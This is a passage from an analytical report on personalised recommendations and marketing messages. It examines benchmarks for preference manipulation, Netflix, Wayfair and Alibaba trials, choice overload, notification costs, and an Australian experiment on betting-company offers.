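The first benchmark can go badly wrong, although it sounds the safest. If Bob were already a believer when he joined, the software would have to keep him one, even if he began to have doubts. The benchmark can also require change. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. Software that followed his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there.

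People often judge better with experience, but their later preferences are also the ones the company has had the most chance to shape. The same problem arises with language models trained on users' approval.

Asking what people would have wanted without the system avoids both problems and allows for ordinary growth, but the answer is hard to find. The 2022 simulations used random recommendations to stand in for having no system, yet people without a recommender don't watch random videos. They ask friends, read reviews and see advertisements, which influence them too. A holdout group comes closer, though its members still live among people who use the system.

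The last benchmark, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, protects every version of the person. Under it, the software should do nothing in Bob's case, which seems right. But suppose the software recommends running to someone who would hate the first run and love all the later ones. If the numbers are the same, all five benchmarks must produce the same results as before. Yet many people would be glad that somebody got them to start running, while few would want anyone to turn them into a conspiracy theorist.

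The two cases differ in whether the new preference is a good one to have, and in how the person came by it. The runner can see what running does for them and can stop, whereas Bob has come to believe things that are false. The question is again whether an influence shows people reasons or bypasses their reasoning, and comparing their earlier and later preferences cannot settle it. *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (Varshney, 2020) suggests measuring this with questionnaires from psychology, which ask how far people act in line with their own values, take an interest in their own experience and resist control by others. The answers could reveal a recommender that leaves people feeling pushed around, but they would be less likely to reveal one that had converted Bob, because he would probably say he was thinking more independently than ever.

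## What do field experiments show about the benefit to customers?

Several large companies have let researchers publish trials in which a random group of customers went without personalisation or kept an older version of it. In most of these trials, the customers with better personalisation used the service more or bought more. Whether a trial also shows that they benefited depends on what the researchers measured. The table lists the usual measures, starting with the least direct indicator of consumer welfare.

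| Measure | What a good result may mean | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and viewing time | People found things they liked | They struggled to find what they wanted, or to stop |
| Purchases | Buyers expected the product to be worth its price | Impulse, or buying here what they would have bought elsewhere |
| Fewer returns, more repeat purchases | Buyers were still content once they had the product | Returning things is a nuisance, or the faults appear later |
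| Estimated consumer surplus | Products were worth more to buyers than they paid | A model that treats every choice as a considered one |

### More viewing on Netflix

Netflix subscribers pay nothing extra to watch a film, so what they pay does not show how much they value it. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at engagement, meaning whether a subscriber watches anything on a given day. They fitted a statistical model to the viewing of two million American subscribers, who could choose from about 7,000 titles, and used it to predict the effect of replacing Netflix's recommender system. Engagement would be 4 per cent lower with matrix factorisation, the method Netflix used about ten years earlier. It would be 12 per cent lower if Netflix recommended titles by general popularity, and 16 per cent lower if it recommended them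 at random.

No subscriber received these replacements. In an experiment to check the model, the researchers showed some people more recommendations from certain categories and others fewer, and recorded what they watched instead. The model's predictions of these switches had a correlation of 0.86 with the results. That is good evidence that the model correctly identifies which titles people treat as substitutes, but weaker evidence about replacing the whole system, which would be a much bigger change than any in the experiment.

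The model also separates the effect of a recommendation from the tastes of the people who receive it. Recommending a title to an average subscriber triples the chance that they watch it. Zielnicki and colleagues compared the people Netflix picks for a title, who see it recommended, with average subscribers who don't. They found that 51 per cent of the difference in viewing arose because the chosen people were likelier to watch the title anyway. Another 42 per cent arose because a recommendation has more effect on them than on average subscribers, so Netflix's software is good at finding people with high uplift. The remaining 7 per cent was the effect that a recommendation would have had on an average subscriber.

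Zielnicki and colleagues "refrain from making precise claims about the user value" of the recommendations. They expect that subscribers who stay longer are generally better off, but their model cannot establish how much better off, or why. Leaving out chance and competing titles, a subscriber in the model watches something when:

Value of the title + bonus for being recommended > value of doing something else

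Suppose a film scores −2 after counting the trouble of finding it, and doing something else scores 0. If recommending the film adds a bonus of 3, its score rises to 1 and the subscriber watches it. If the bonus reflects time saved on searching, the subscriber is better off by 1. If it reflects only the attention a large picture draws at the top of the screen, the subscriber is worse off by 2. Netflix would record the same viewing in both cases.

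A second Netflix study comes closer to measuring satisfaction. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on 8.56 million subscribers that ran for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix's engineers made during the trial. The second group watched 0.37 per cent more hours, played 1.2 per cent more distinct titles and watched something on 0.21 per cent more days. The improvements moved recommendations away from the biggest hits and towards moderately popular titles.

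The second group also gave 0.57 per cent more positive ratings and completed 1.3 per cent more titles, where a title counted as completed after 15 minutes of viewing. (The result was the same with thresholds of 30 and 45 minutes.) But the share of plays that earned a positive rating fell slightly, and so did the share that people watched for at least 30 minutes. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the better recommender led people to play a few extra titles that they liked less, since ratings tend to fall as people play more titles. They could not establish whether it also led people to better titles in place of the ones they would have played anyway. Whether subscribers gained overall depends on what they would otherwise have done with the extra time they spent watching.

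The sleep-reminder experiment on a Chinese video app, described earlier, gives a reason not to judge customer benefit by viewing time. Celebrities told people to go to bed, and overall use rose by 2.18 per cent, on an app where a typical user already spends about 1.8 hours a day. That is about six times the gain in viewing time from two months of work by Netflix's engineers. Luo and colleagues describe the increase as an improvement in matching videos to viewers, but it was a failure by the campaign's own aim of getting people to go to bed.

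### More purchases at Wayfair and Alibaba

A purchase is better evidence of benefit than a click, because the customer pays for it. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports a trial at Wayfair, an American online furniture retailer and Zuber's employer. From January 2020 to December 2021, Wayfair randomly assigned nine million customers to see either product lists based on their own browsing or lists of bestsellers. In the first group, a customer who had clicked on blue dining chairs would find blue chairs near the top of the list on the next visit. Both groups saw the same list on a first visit, because Wayfair knew nothing about them yet, so the average effects include many people for whom little or nothing changed.

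Most of the analysis covers the 635,267 customers who looked at dining chairs, a category with more than 30,000 products and an average price of $432. Personalisation made no measurable difference to how many products they clicked on. It raised purchases and revenue by about 2 per cent each, and Wayfair's profit by 1.5 per cent. Among all nine million customers, revenue rose by 0.9 per cent and profit by 0.6 per cent.

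The evidence is mostly against the idea that those gains came from steering, meaning that Wayfair directed customers to whatever earned it the most. Buyers in the personalised group chose products that were 0.5 per cent more expensive, but Wayfair's profit on what each of them bought was not measurably higher. Jin (2024), in *Discussion of Korganbekova & Kuber*, slides for a conference of the US Federal Trade Commission, asked how this fits with the 1.5 per cent rise in profit. The results probably differ because the 1.5 per cent is an average over all customers, including those who bought nothing, so it rises when more people buy or when they buy more often. Personalisation seems to have raised Wayfair's profit by producing more sales rather than by moving buyers to products with higher margins.

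The effects reported from Alibaba, the Chinese online marketplace, are much larger. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, studied 555,800 customers in an experiment designed to imitate a strict privacy law. Half the customers kept their usual homepage recommendations, according to a summary of the same title (2023) by USC Marshall, the business school where Sun then taught. For the other half, the software could not use personal data such as past clicks and purchases. A summary by the Chinese business school CKGSB (2024) reports that, without personal data, the rate of clicks on recommendations fell by 75 per cent, page views by 34 per cent and the value of sales by 81 per cent.

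These figures show that Alibaba's homepage sold far less without personal data, but they are a poor guide to what customers lost. The test lasted only seven hours, according to Korganbekova and Zuber. Someone who found nothing of interest on the homepage that afternoon could have used the search box, gone to another shop or come back the next day. In the Amazon browsing data discussed at the start, at least three-quarters of clicks on recommendations would probably have happened anyway. The Alibaba test was also too short to measure returns or regret, or for customers to form new habits.

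The replacement was also crude. Without personal data, the number of different products on the homepage fell from 4 million to about 280,000, and CKGSB reports that the top 1,000 products filled 90 per cent of the places. A company that had to work without personal data for years would surely do better, for example by asking customers what they were looking for. Three of the five researchers worked for Alibaba, which had an interest in showing that such a law would be costly.

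The experiment is more informative about who benefits from personalisation. Browsing and purchases fell most among women, newer customers and people from smaller cities and towns, according to USC Marshall. These customers may have had tastes too specialised for a national bestseller list, or fewer local shops to use instead. Small sellers lost 90 per cent of their sales by value, and leading sellers lost 79 per cent. Similarly, in Wayfair's trial, sellers with below-average sales earned 20 per cent more when the lists were personalised.

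### Fewer returns and more repeat purchases

Returns and repeat purchases are closer measures of customer welfare because customers make these decisions after the product has arrived. Korganbekova and Zuber report that customers shown personalised lists were 10 per cent less likely to return a product and 2.3 per cent more likely to buy again in the same category. These are the most encouraging results in the published trials, but both need careful interpretation.

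The 10 per cent reduction in returns applies only to customers in the personalised group who bought a product the software had picked for them. Wayfair normally personalises the first 72 places in a list, so many people in that group bought something from further down. They were no less likely to return it than customers with bestseller lists, and across all product categories they were very slightly more likely to. The reduction for the whole personalised group must therefore be smaller than 10 per cent. On the published figures, it is still a reduction if more than about a tenth of the group's purchases were products picked for them.

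The claim that personalisation caused the difference is also weakened because Wayfair randomised who got a personalised list, but not who bought from the personalised part of it. That part can include products the customer has clicked on before. Someone who buys a chair after looking at it on three separate days probably knows what they are getting, and might be less likely to return it however the software ranked it.

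The percentages are also changes in odds, and the underlying rates changed little. The regression implies that customers returned about 6.1 per cent of purchases in the bestseller group, compared with 5.6 per cent for products picked for them. The 2.3 per cent figure for repeat purchases covers dining chairs over one year and corresponds to a rise from about 67.4 to 67.9 per cent of buyers. That estimate is only about twice its standard error, so it could just about be due to chance. Across all categories, the one-year effect was smaller, at 1.2 per cent, but much more certain.

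Korganbekova and Zuber interpret repeat purchases as a sign of satisfaction, because people often buy one or two chairs, try them out and order the rest of the set if they like them. But the customer's lists were still personalised on the return visit, and may have put the same chair near the top. Part of the increase in repeat purchases could therefore come from people finding the matching chair more easily, which is a real benefit but a different one from being well advised in the first place.

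Customers with personalised lists were also slightly less likely to use filters, and those who bought did so in 3.6 per cent fewer days, although this last estimate is also uncertain. Overall, the evidence from Wayfair suggests a small average benefit. Returns are informative here because buyers discover most of a dining chair's faults within weeks. They would be much less informative about a product whose faults stay hidden for longer than the seller accepts returns, like the glossy products described earlier.

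### What the gain is worth in money

No trial can observe consumer surplus directly, so researchers estimate it with a model of how people choose.

*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, by Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, uses data from an experiment in which a large online retailer introduced personalised rankings. Customers who saw these rankings searched more and bought more than those who saw a single list of bestsellers. The researchers also inferred the retailer's aims from its rankings. The algorithm placed profitable products higher than customers' tastes would justify, so it must have given some weight to profit. Consumer surplus still rose substantially compared with the bestseller list. So a seller can favour profitable products in its recommendations and still leave customers better off, as long as customers gain more from better matching than they lose from that favouritism.

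The study by Donnelly and colleagues supports the Wayfair findings less than it seems to, because Zielnicki and colleagues identify its retailer as Wayfair too. The two studies used different methods, and Donnelly and colleagues declare no financial ties to the company, but neither study shows what happens at a retailer that puts more weight on profit.

Korganbekova and Zuber also estimated welfare in dollars, in a simulation separate from their two-year trial. They built a model of how people scroll, click and buy, fitted it to the behaviour of several thousand customers looking for dining chairs, and then simulated 10,000 shoppers. A shopper's welfare was the value of the chair they bought, allowing for its price, minus the effort of finding it. In the main sample, that effort was estimated at 11 cents per scroll and 20 cents per click. Welfare was $25.30 per purchase with personalised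 lists and $16.40 with bestseller lists. The estimated benefit of personalisation is therefore $8.90 per purchase, although the paper's conclusion gives it as $25.

The main purpose of the simulation was to find out what happens when privacy rules leave Wayfair with poorer data. It considered two changes to web browsers:

- Apple's Safari can delete a site's tracking files after seven days without a visit, so that Wayfair no longer recognises a returning customer who hasn't logged in. This reduced estimated welfare by $4.78.
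- Google planned to stop its Chrome browser from accepting files that track people from one site to another. This reduced estimated welfare by $6.98, from about $25 to $18.

The paper's introduction associates the fall to $18 with Safari, but its detailed results associate it with Chrome. With the poorer data, personalised lists still beat bestseller lists by roughly $2 to $4 per purchase. The losses fell mainly on people who find searching a burden, who lost $8.51 each under the Safari rule, compared with $1.06 for everyone else.

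In *Discussion of "Balancing User Privacy and Personalization"*, Shriver (2024) comments that losses of 20 to 30 per cent "seem large" and may be an artefact of the data or of how the model values scrolling. This doubt is reasonable, because turning personalisation off completely in the real trial changed revenue by only about 2 per cent. Welfare could change more than revenue if people bought nearly as many chairs but liked them less, but the trial also produced only a small difference in returns. The simulation also assumes that customers would not respond to worse lists by logging in, although doing so would restore most of Wayfair's data.

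"Welfare" here excludes any benefit people get from privacy itself. Jin asks why customers worry about tracking, and whether better product lists are worth it if the same data also allow personalised prices and advertising. Someone who would pay $10 a year not to be tracked might reasonably give up the better list of chairs.

Both estimates of surplus also rely on revealed preference. Korganbekova and Zuber's model assumes that shoppers learn exactly what a chair is worth to them as soon as they click on it. This rules out disappointment after delivery, yet shoppers in the trial returned about one purchase in seventeen. The assumption may be close enough for a $400 chair that people have considered over several visits. It would be much less reliable for a late-night snack or a free bet, because a model of this kind would count every impulsive purchase as a gain.

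### How the comparison affects the result

The benefit of personalisation always depends on what it is compared with. In the Netflix model, the current system's benefit is 16 per cent when compared with random recommendations, but 4 per cent when compared with the company's older method. Alibaba's figures use the weakest comparison of all. A bestseller list is a fairer comparison because many shops use one, but personalised recommendations can still beat it easily when tastes differ as much as they do over furniture.

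None of these trials compared the company's personalised system with one that used the same data purely for the customer's benefit. The film-rental simulation described earlier made a similar comparison, though with little personalisation, and found that ordering films for profit reduced customers' surplus by about 8 per cent. Personalisation can therefore be better for customers than a bestseller list and still give them less than it could. A regulator considering a ban on personalisation needs to know how it compares with a bestseller list. To decide whether to require recommendations to serve the customer, the regulator needs a comparison with a system designed to do that.

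Trials that divide customers at random can also miss changes that affect everybody. *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing* finds that putting each customer's best matches first may lead sellers to charge more. Both groups in a trial would usually face the higher prices, so comparing the groups would show better matches for some customers but miss the price increase. This could happen at Wayfair, which sets its retail prices with software that takes sellers' costs and discounts into account. Detecting the increase would require comparing whole product categories or regions rather than individual customers.

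### Who runs the trials, and whom the averages hide

Only the companies can run experiments on this scale, and they have a stake in the results. All six researchers on the second Netflix study were Netflix employees, and most of those on the first were employees with a financial stake in the company. The published tables omit Wayfair's profit margins for legal reasons, so outsiders cannot check how much it could have gained by steering customers toward more profitable products. Companies also decide which experiments to make public. A retailer that found its recommendations led to more returns would probably fix them or not report the result.

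The findings are still useful. Random assignment prevents many of the errors that would make a company look good, and the Netflix researchers published the fall in the share of positive ratings even though it reflected poorly on their employer. The greater danger is in what companies choose to measure. They routinely record clicks, hours and revenue because they need these figures to run the business, but they have less reason to ask customers six months later whether they are glad they bought something.

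Nearly all the results are averages, and some customers can lose seriously even when the average customer gains. Suppose that personalisation makes 95 customers out of 100 better off by £2 each and the other five worse off by £18 each. The average customer gains £1, and the trial would look like a success. If the five lose because they buy things they can't resist, their purchases will add to the apparent benefit. Conversely, in Dubé and Misra's study of personalised prices, most buyers would have paid less although buyers as a whole lost. Researchers can look for such patterns by reporting results separately for heavy users, people in debt or people who have tried to cut down. Korganbekova and Zuber did this for people who dislike searching and people who are sensitive to price, but only in the simulation.

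Proactive offers are the largest gap in this evidence. In all the shopping and film trials, people had already opened a shop or an app, and the experiment changed what they found there. They already wanted a chair or a film, and the software helped them choose one. A message to someone who was not thinking about chairs can prompt a purchase that would not otherwise have happened, so the main question is whether they needed another chair. The Wayfair trial randomised only the lists on the company's own site, although about 26 per cent of Wayfair's traffic came through display advertising, which includes adverts that follow people to other sites after they have looked at a product. The notification trials on Douyin and the delivery app did test unrequested messages, but their measures do not show whether buyers were pleased with their purchases a month later.

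## When do offers and choices become too many?

Overload is the point at which adding more options or messages makes decisions or experience worse. Each addition is a small burden, since one more chair on a list takes a shopper almost no effort and an unrequested message takes its recipient a few seconds. People use the word to complain that a shop has too many options, that each option comes with too much information, or that too many messages arrive. Unlike a long list of options, which a shopper can stop looking through, messages interrupt people who weren't looking for anything.

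### Too many options

In 2000 the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the experiment that made choice overload famous. They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 exotic jams, and gave everyone who approached it a coupon for $1 off a jar. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3 per cent of them bought jam, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one. In a second study, people who chose from 30 chocolates enjoyed choosing more than people who chose from 6, but found it harder. They rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 in the other group.

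Earlier sections described extra options that harm buyers by tempting them, or by giving the seller another bad product to push. Choice overload would be stranger, because it could happen even when every option is good and the seller is honest.

*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants in total. The small sets averaged seven options and the large ones 34. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12, where a positive number means that people with the larger set were less satisfied or less likely to choose. Scheibehenne had also repeated the jam study with 504 people in a German supermarket and found no overload. When shops have cut their ranges, sales have sometimes risen, but in many cases they have fallen or stayed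 the same.

An average near zero could mean that overload hardly ever happens, or that it happens to some people while others benefit from more choice. The individual experiments differed by more than chance would explain, although most of the excess came from a dozen with extreme results in one direction or the other. Several of the experiments compared two conditions:

| Choice | Condition | Effect of larger set | Condition | Effect of larger set |
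|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | Had an ideal in mind | −0.36 | Had no ideal in mind | 0.72 |
| Pencils | Differed in one attribute | −0.12 | Differed in six | 0.81 |
| MP3 players | Differed in four attributes | −0.28 | Differed in nine | 0.54 |
| Chocolates | No time pressure | 0.08 | Time pressure | 1.21 |

These experiments were small, with 21 to 80 people behind each figure, and Scheibehenne and colleagues found that published studies reported somewhat more overload than unpublished ones. People who know what they want did better with more options, and this result is firmer because it held across the whole collection of studies.

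In 2015, Alexander Chernev and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 99 observations that focused on when choice overload occurs. It identified four factors, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems*: how complex the set of options is, how difficult the task is, how unsure people are of their preferences, and what they are trying to do. A set is complex when, for example, each option is better in some ways and worse in others. As for people's aims, someone who means to buy has to settle on one option, unlike someone who is only browsing.

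A large range should therefore be fairly harmless to someone who opens a furniture site looking for a grey two-seater sofa. Proactive offers more often reach people who haven't thought about what they want. An email that announces 30 unfamiliar products and a sale ending at midnight combines several of the conditions in which overload has appeared, even if the shop's full catalogue doesn't overwhelm anyone.

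### Too much information

In 1974 Jacob Jacoby and co-authors proposed that the quality of consumers' decisions follows an inverted U, improving as people get more information and then falling once there is more than they can process. They measured information by multiplying the number of options by the number of facts about each one, so four detergents with six facts each and twelve detergents with two facts each would both count as 24 pieces of information.

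Critics, including Malhotra in 1982 and Keller and Staelin in 1987, argued that the number of options and the number of facts have separate effects. The two detergent displays were quite different tasks, and a random choice would find the best product a quarter of the time among four but only a twelfth of the time among twelve. Accuracy could therefore fall as the range grew even if no one was confused. Li and colleagues cite later work showing that extra facts can improve decisions when they help people tell products apart.

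The pencil experiment suggests how to reconcile these findings. Details help shoppers compare a few products, but each additional detail makes a long list harder to compare. A shop can therefore shorten the list and keep the details, which is roughly what a good recommender does.

Companies may miss overload if they test their sales software on simulated shoppers. According to Li and colleagues, shoppers simulated by language models can read any amount of text without strain, so they accept recommendations that people would put off deciding about. Their remedy is a module, calibrated on Chernev's results, that makes the simulated shoppers hesitate.

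### Does personalisation add to the load?

Gartner (2025), a consultancy that advises marketing departments, surveyed 1,464 consumers and business buyers in North America, Britain, Australia and New Zealand in November and December 2024. Those who had encountered personalisation during a recent purchase were twice as likely to feel overwhelmed by the amount of information, 2.8 times as likely to feel time pressure and 1.8 times as likely to pay a premium. Gartner reports that personalised marketing gave 53 per cent of customers negative experiences, and that these customers were 3.2 times as likely to regret a purchase and 44 per cent less likely to buy again.

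The survey can't show that personalisation caused any of this. Someone who spends a month choosing accounting software will see far more personalised offers than someone buying socks, and would probably feel more overwhelmed even without them. People who regret a purchase may also judge the marketing more harshly in hindsight. Gartner's headline is that personalisation "can triple the likelihood of customer regret", but the figure of 3.2 applies to customers who had a bad experience, not to everyone who received personalised offers. The press release also omits the underlying rates, so "twice as likely" could mean a rise from 5 to 10 per cent or from 40 to 80.

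Gartner uses the survey to promote what it calls active personalisation, such as quizzes that help buyers work out what they need. *Personalized Marketing*, a Gartner page for marketing executives, says that 48 per cent of personalised communications seem irrelevant or intrusive to customers. It also says that personalised marketing gives clarity to people overwhelmed by choice, and both claims could be true if they describe different messages.

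A randomised trial supports the claim that recommendations reduce overload. Scherpinski and Lessmann (2021), in *Personalization in E-Grocery*, studied 24,527 customers of a German online grocer with about 22,000 products. For a month in 2017, one group saw product lists with about seven personalised items at the top, followed by the rest in order of popularity. The other group saw lists with the first 4,000 places personalised. With more personalisation, the typical time between adding one item to the basket and adding the next fell from 67 seconds to 63.7, which saves roughly a minute on a basket of 20 items, and revenue rose by 7 per cent.

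The trial's headline result, a 29.4 per cent reduction in "information overload", is less direct. It measures the average position of purchased items in a ranking of the whole shop, using orders from a single day. That position moved up from 3,454 to 2,438, but customers didn't need to scroll through the ranking, since they could use the search box or go straight to a section such as dairy. Scherpinski and Lessmann did not ask customers whether they felt overwhelmed. Both groups also had some personalisation, so the trial shows that a longer personalised list beat a shorter one.

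Even so, the time saving is better evidence than Gartner's survey, and it fits the Wayfair trial, in which customers with personalised lists used filters slightly less. Grocery shoppers mostly know what they want and buy it repeatedly, which makes it easier for the software to recommend products to them.

### Messages in the first few weeks

People usually use a service more when it sends them a few messages rather than none. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020) describes a trial in which LinkedIn sent new members one or two notifications during their first week. Before the trial, many new members received none. Average engagement rose, mainly among those most at risk of dropping out. According to Engaging News Project's *Mobile News Notifications*, 27 per cent of people asked to install a news app with notifications said they used it at least daily, compared with 12 per cent of those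 asked to install it without them. In *The Effect of Timing and Frequency of Push Notifications on Usage*, a small trial of a stress-management app with 77 participants, people viewed more notifications when the app sent them daily rather than occasionally, but this made no meaningful difference to how much they used the app.

Companies that already send many notifications can often send fewer without losing engagement. Instagram used to send its daily digest of friends' stories to the people it predicted would click. Its owner, Meta (2022), noticed that many of them were heavy users who would have seen the stories anyway. It dropped half of the eligible digests at random to estimate how much a digest increased each person's engagement, then sent digests only where the estimated increase was high. Meta reports that the number of digests fell "substantially" and engagement did not decline,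 but gives no figures.

*Should I send this notification?* (2022) reports a similar result for software that accounted for each notification's later effects on the user. The software sent fewer notifications, people opened a larger share of them, and the number of daily users rose. Simply raising the limit on notifications also increased daily users slightly. It seemed to reduce the number of users the company could still reach, but that decline could have been due to chance.

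Better timing and wording may also reduce annoyance without reducing the number of messages. In *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging*, Jeunen and Wheeler (2025) tested their employer's software on 6.4 million users of a tax-filing app over two months. Its messages led to 21 per cent fewer unsubscriptions than the app's usual campaigns. More people filed early, although the difference had disappeared by the deadline. Jeunen and Wheeler credit the software with learning when not to send, but they report that the fall in unsubscriptions did not come from sending less. The software may instead have learned when to send and what to write.

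### What happens after a year?

Few companies run these tests for long enough to see whether the early results last. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that Facebook ran one for more than a year, filtering notifications so that people received only relevant ones. Time spent on Facebook fell at first, and a company that judged the change by this early result would have abandoned it. After a year, though, people with filtered notifications were spending more time on Facebook than the control group.

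Pinterest, the image-sharing site, found a different pattern when it tested badges, the small counters on an app's icon. In an experiment that lasted more than a year, the number of daily users rose by 7 per cent soon after the badges appeared, though the gain later shrank to 2.5 per cent. The badges evidently lost some of their novelty without driving people away.

Facebook's result is probably the exception. Sigerson and colleagues report that 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities met at a workshop and mostly agreed that effects seldom change direction over time. They also mostly agreed that published accounts exaggerate how often this happens, because reversals make better stories. In 95 per cent of 200 experiments at Netflix, the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results after two months. Reversals are more likely when a change affects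 the quality or relevance of what people see, as filtering out irrelevant notifications does. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, for example, viewing time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks but up after three months.

Two months may still be too short. The experts said that on social media a change in ranking can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily use. If notifications work at that speed and their effect builds up smoothly, a two-week test would detect less than a third of the eventual effect. Companies can also spoil their own measures. One participant described a team that learns that people who are active after seven days tend to stay, then sends everyone a notification on the seventh day. The early figure improves, but it no longer predicts who will stay.

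All of these trials measure use rather than satisfaction. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* says the software predicts how likely someone is to want a notification, but the signals it lists include how many notifications of that type they have clicked and how recently they used Facebook. Someone who opens every birthday reminder out of guilt would therefore appear to want them.

### What does one message cost?

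Suppose a shop sends a message that earns it 2p per recipient. One recipient in 1,000 unsubscribes, and each subscriber is worth £30 in future business. Reading or dismissing the message takes five seconds, worth about 1.4p at £10 an hour.

| | Per message | Per million messages |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from the message | +2p | +£20,000 |
| Future business lost (0.1% × £30) | −3p | −£30,000 |
| **Result for the shop** | **−1p** | **−£10,000** |
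| Recipients' time, which the shop doesn't pay for | −1.4p | −£13,900 |

The shop loses money, but its first weekly report will look excellent. If the 1,000 people who left would each have brought in £30 spread evenly over two years, the shop would lose only about £290 of business in the first week, against £20,000 earned. After a full year, the lost business would come to £15,000, and the campaign would still seem to have made £5,000. The loss would appear only after about 16 months. A shop can avoid this mistake by deducting £30 for every unsubscription on the day it happens. Douyin's formula for notifications, described at the start, similarly subtracts a penalty when users switch them off.

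The shop profits from the message if fewer than one recipient in 1,500 unsubscribes. A 21 per cent reduction, as in the tax-filing trial, wouldn't be enough, because the shop would still lose about 0.4p per message. If better targeting halved the unsubscribe rate, the shop would make 0.5p per message and have a reason to continue, but each recipient would still lose time worth 1.4p. If one recipient in 100 bought something, those buyers would have to gain an average of £1.40 from their purchases for recipients as a group to break even, and the other 99 would each have lost five seconds with no benefit.

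The shop could also halve the rate at which people unsubscribe by hiding the link. Its accounts would show the same improvement, but recipients would be worse off. A fall in unsubscriptions is good news for recipients only if unsubscribing is still as easy as before.

Damgaard and Gravert (2016), in *The hidden costs of nudging*, made this calculation using an experiment with the Danish charity DanChurchAid and about 17,000 of its previous donors. Everyone received an email asking for a donation within ten days, and a randomly chosen group also received a reminder after a week. The reminder increased both donations and unsubscriptions. After allowing for the future donations it would lose, the charity gained about $0.18 per reminder.

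A second experiment varied one sentence in an email to 43,000 previous donors. People told that the charity would write only once in the next three months were less likely to unsubscribe than people told that it wrote about once a month, and no less likely to donate. Damgaard and Gravert estimated from these responses that the annoyance of each reminder cost recipients who gave nothing the equivalent of $2.35, about 13 times the charity's gain.

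That estimate of $2.35 per email seems high, because it implies that someone who receives ten unwanted emails a day would pay $23.50 a day to avoid them. It depends on a model in which people consider all the future emails they would avoid by unsubscribing, and it may include guilt at ignoring a good cause, which a shoe advert wouldn't provoke. But few recipients donated, and even if the true cost were a tenth as high, it would still exceed the charity's gain.

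Neither calculation includes what people may lose by acting on a message. When a betting company writes to someone who is trying to stop gambling, that loss can be far greater than the value of five seconds of their time.

### Why do many senders together send too much?

Each sender in these examples at least bears the cost of losing its own subscribers, but not the cost of making people less willing to read everybody else's messages. Suppose 20 companies write to the same person. One extra message from any of them earns its sender 2p but makes the person less attentive to the rest, which costs the other 19 companies 0.2p each, or 3.8p in total. Each company still gains by sending one, but if all 20 do, each earns 2p from its own message and loses 3.8p because of the others. They would all do better if they all held back, but a company that held back alone would give up its 2p and still lose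 money because of its rivals' messages.

*Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2016), a study in which volunteers spent 24 hours without push notifications, warned of a "wild-west land-grab phase" in which more and more apps and websites were competing to interrupt people. It warned that overuse could eventually make notifications less useful to everyone, including for recommendations people would welcome. More than half of the participants later reduced the notifications they received, and two said they would leave them off permanently. In an earlier study of email notifications, however, all the participants switched them back on afterwards.

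When people unsubscribe from a shop that emails too often, only that shop loses a way to reach them. If they switch off all notifications instead, even a company that sent two a year can no longer notify them, so it gets little reward for its restraint.

A company can keep its departments from collectively sending customers too many messages by setting one limit for all of them. When the messages come from different companies, only a control that applies to every sender can limit the total, such as a phone's settings or a legal limit on notifications. Phone users rarely change those settings, and someone who silences all notifications to escape sales messages may also miss a fraud warning from their bank.

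## Who is drawn into use or spending they regret?

Messages from betting companies can harm the people who receive them. *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (Rockloff, Browne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that tested this with 227 Australians who regularly bet on sports and races. About half had scores in the moderate-risk or problem range of a standard gambling questionnaire. The researchers asked one group to opt out of emails, texts, app notifications and phone calls from every betting company they had an account with, and to send proof. People in the other group had also said they were willing to opt out, but kept receiving the messages. For 14 days in August 2023, participants reported every 48 hours what they had bet and whether betting had caused them any of ten short-term harms, such as distress.

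| | Kept receiving offers | Opted out | Difference | Model estimate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets over 14 days | 12.5 | 9.6 | −23% | −0.11 (−0.20 to −0.03) |
| Money staked over 14 days | A$185.50 | A$113.40 | −39% | −0.53 (−0.84 to −0.21) |
| Harms per 48 hours | 0.77 | 0.25 | −67% | −0.22 (−0.36 to −0.07) |

The percentages compare averages, but the confidence intervals come from a statistical model that compresses large values so that a few heavy bettors don't dominate the result. The intervals are therefore not ranges for the percentages. None of the intervals includes zero, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the true reduction in bets, for instance, could be well above or below 23 per cent.

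### How far can the betting experiment be trusted?

The main weakness is that most people who were asked to opt out never showed that they had. Rockloff and colleagues excluded 151 people for this reason, leaving 96, or about 39 per cent of those asked, while the control group did not have to prove anything. People who will find and switch off every source of betting offers may be more organised than those who won't, or keener to cut down. The two groups had similar gambling-risk scores at the start, which is some reassurance, but 70 per cent of the control group bet on races at least weekly, against 59 per cent of those who opted out.

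Suppose the offers had no effect, and that the people assigned to opt out would, as a group, have bet just like the control group. By a rough calculation, the 151 people who sent no proof would then have had to place about one and a half times as many bets as the 96 who did, stake twice as much money and report more than four times as many harms to produce the gaps in the table. Differences between those who sent proof and those who didn't could therefore explain the gap in bets fairly easily, but they would have to be very large to explain the gap in harms.

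All the results are self-reported, and participants knew whether they had opted out. Some may have cut down because the request made them think of taking a break. The amounts staked may also include free bets, which the control group was more likely to receive. Rockloff and colleagues say this would make the gap look smaller, but it seems more likely to make it look bigger, because the control group would be reporting some of the companies' money as its own. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance or ask about other kinds of gambling, and two weeks is too short to show whether the change would last. The gap in the number of bets was already narrowing by the end.

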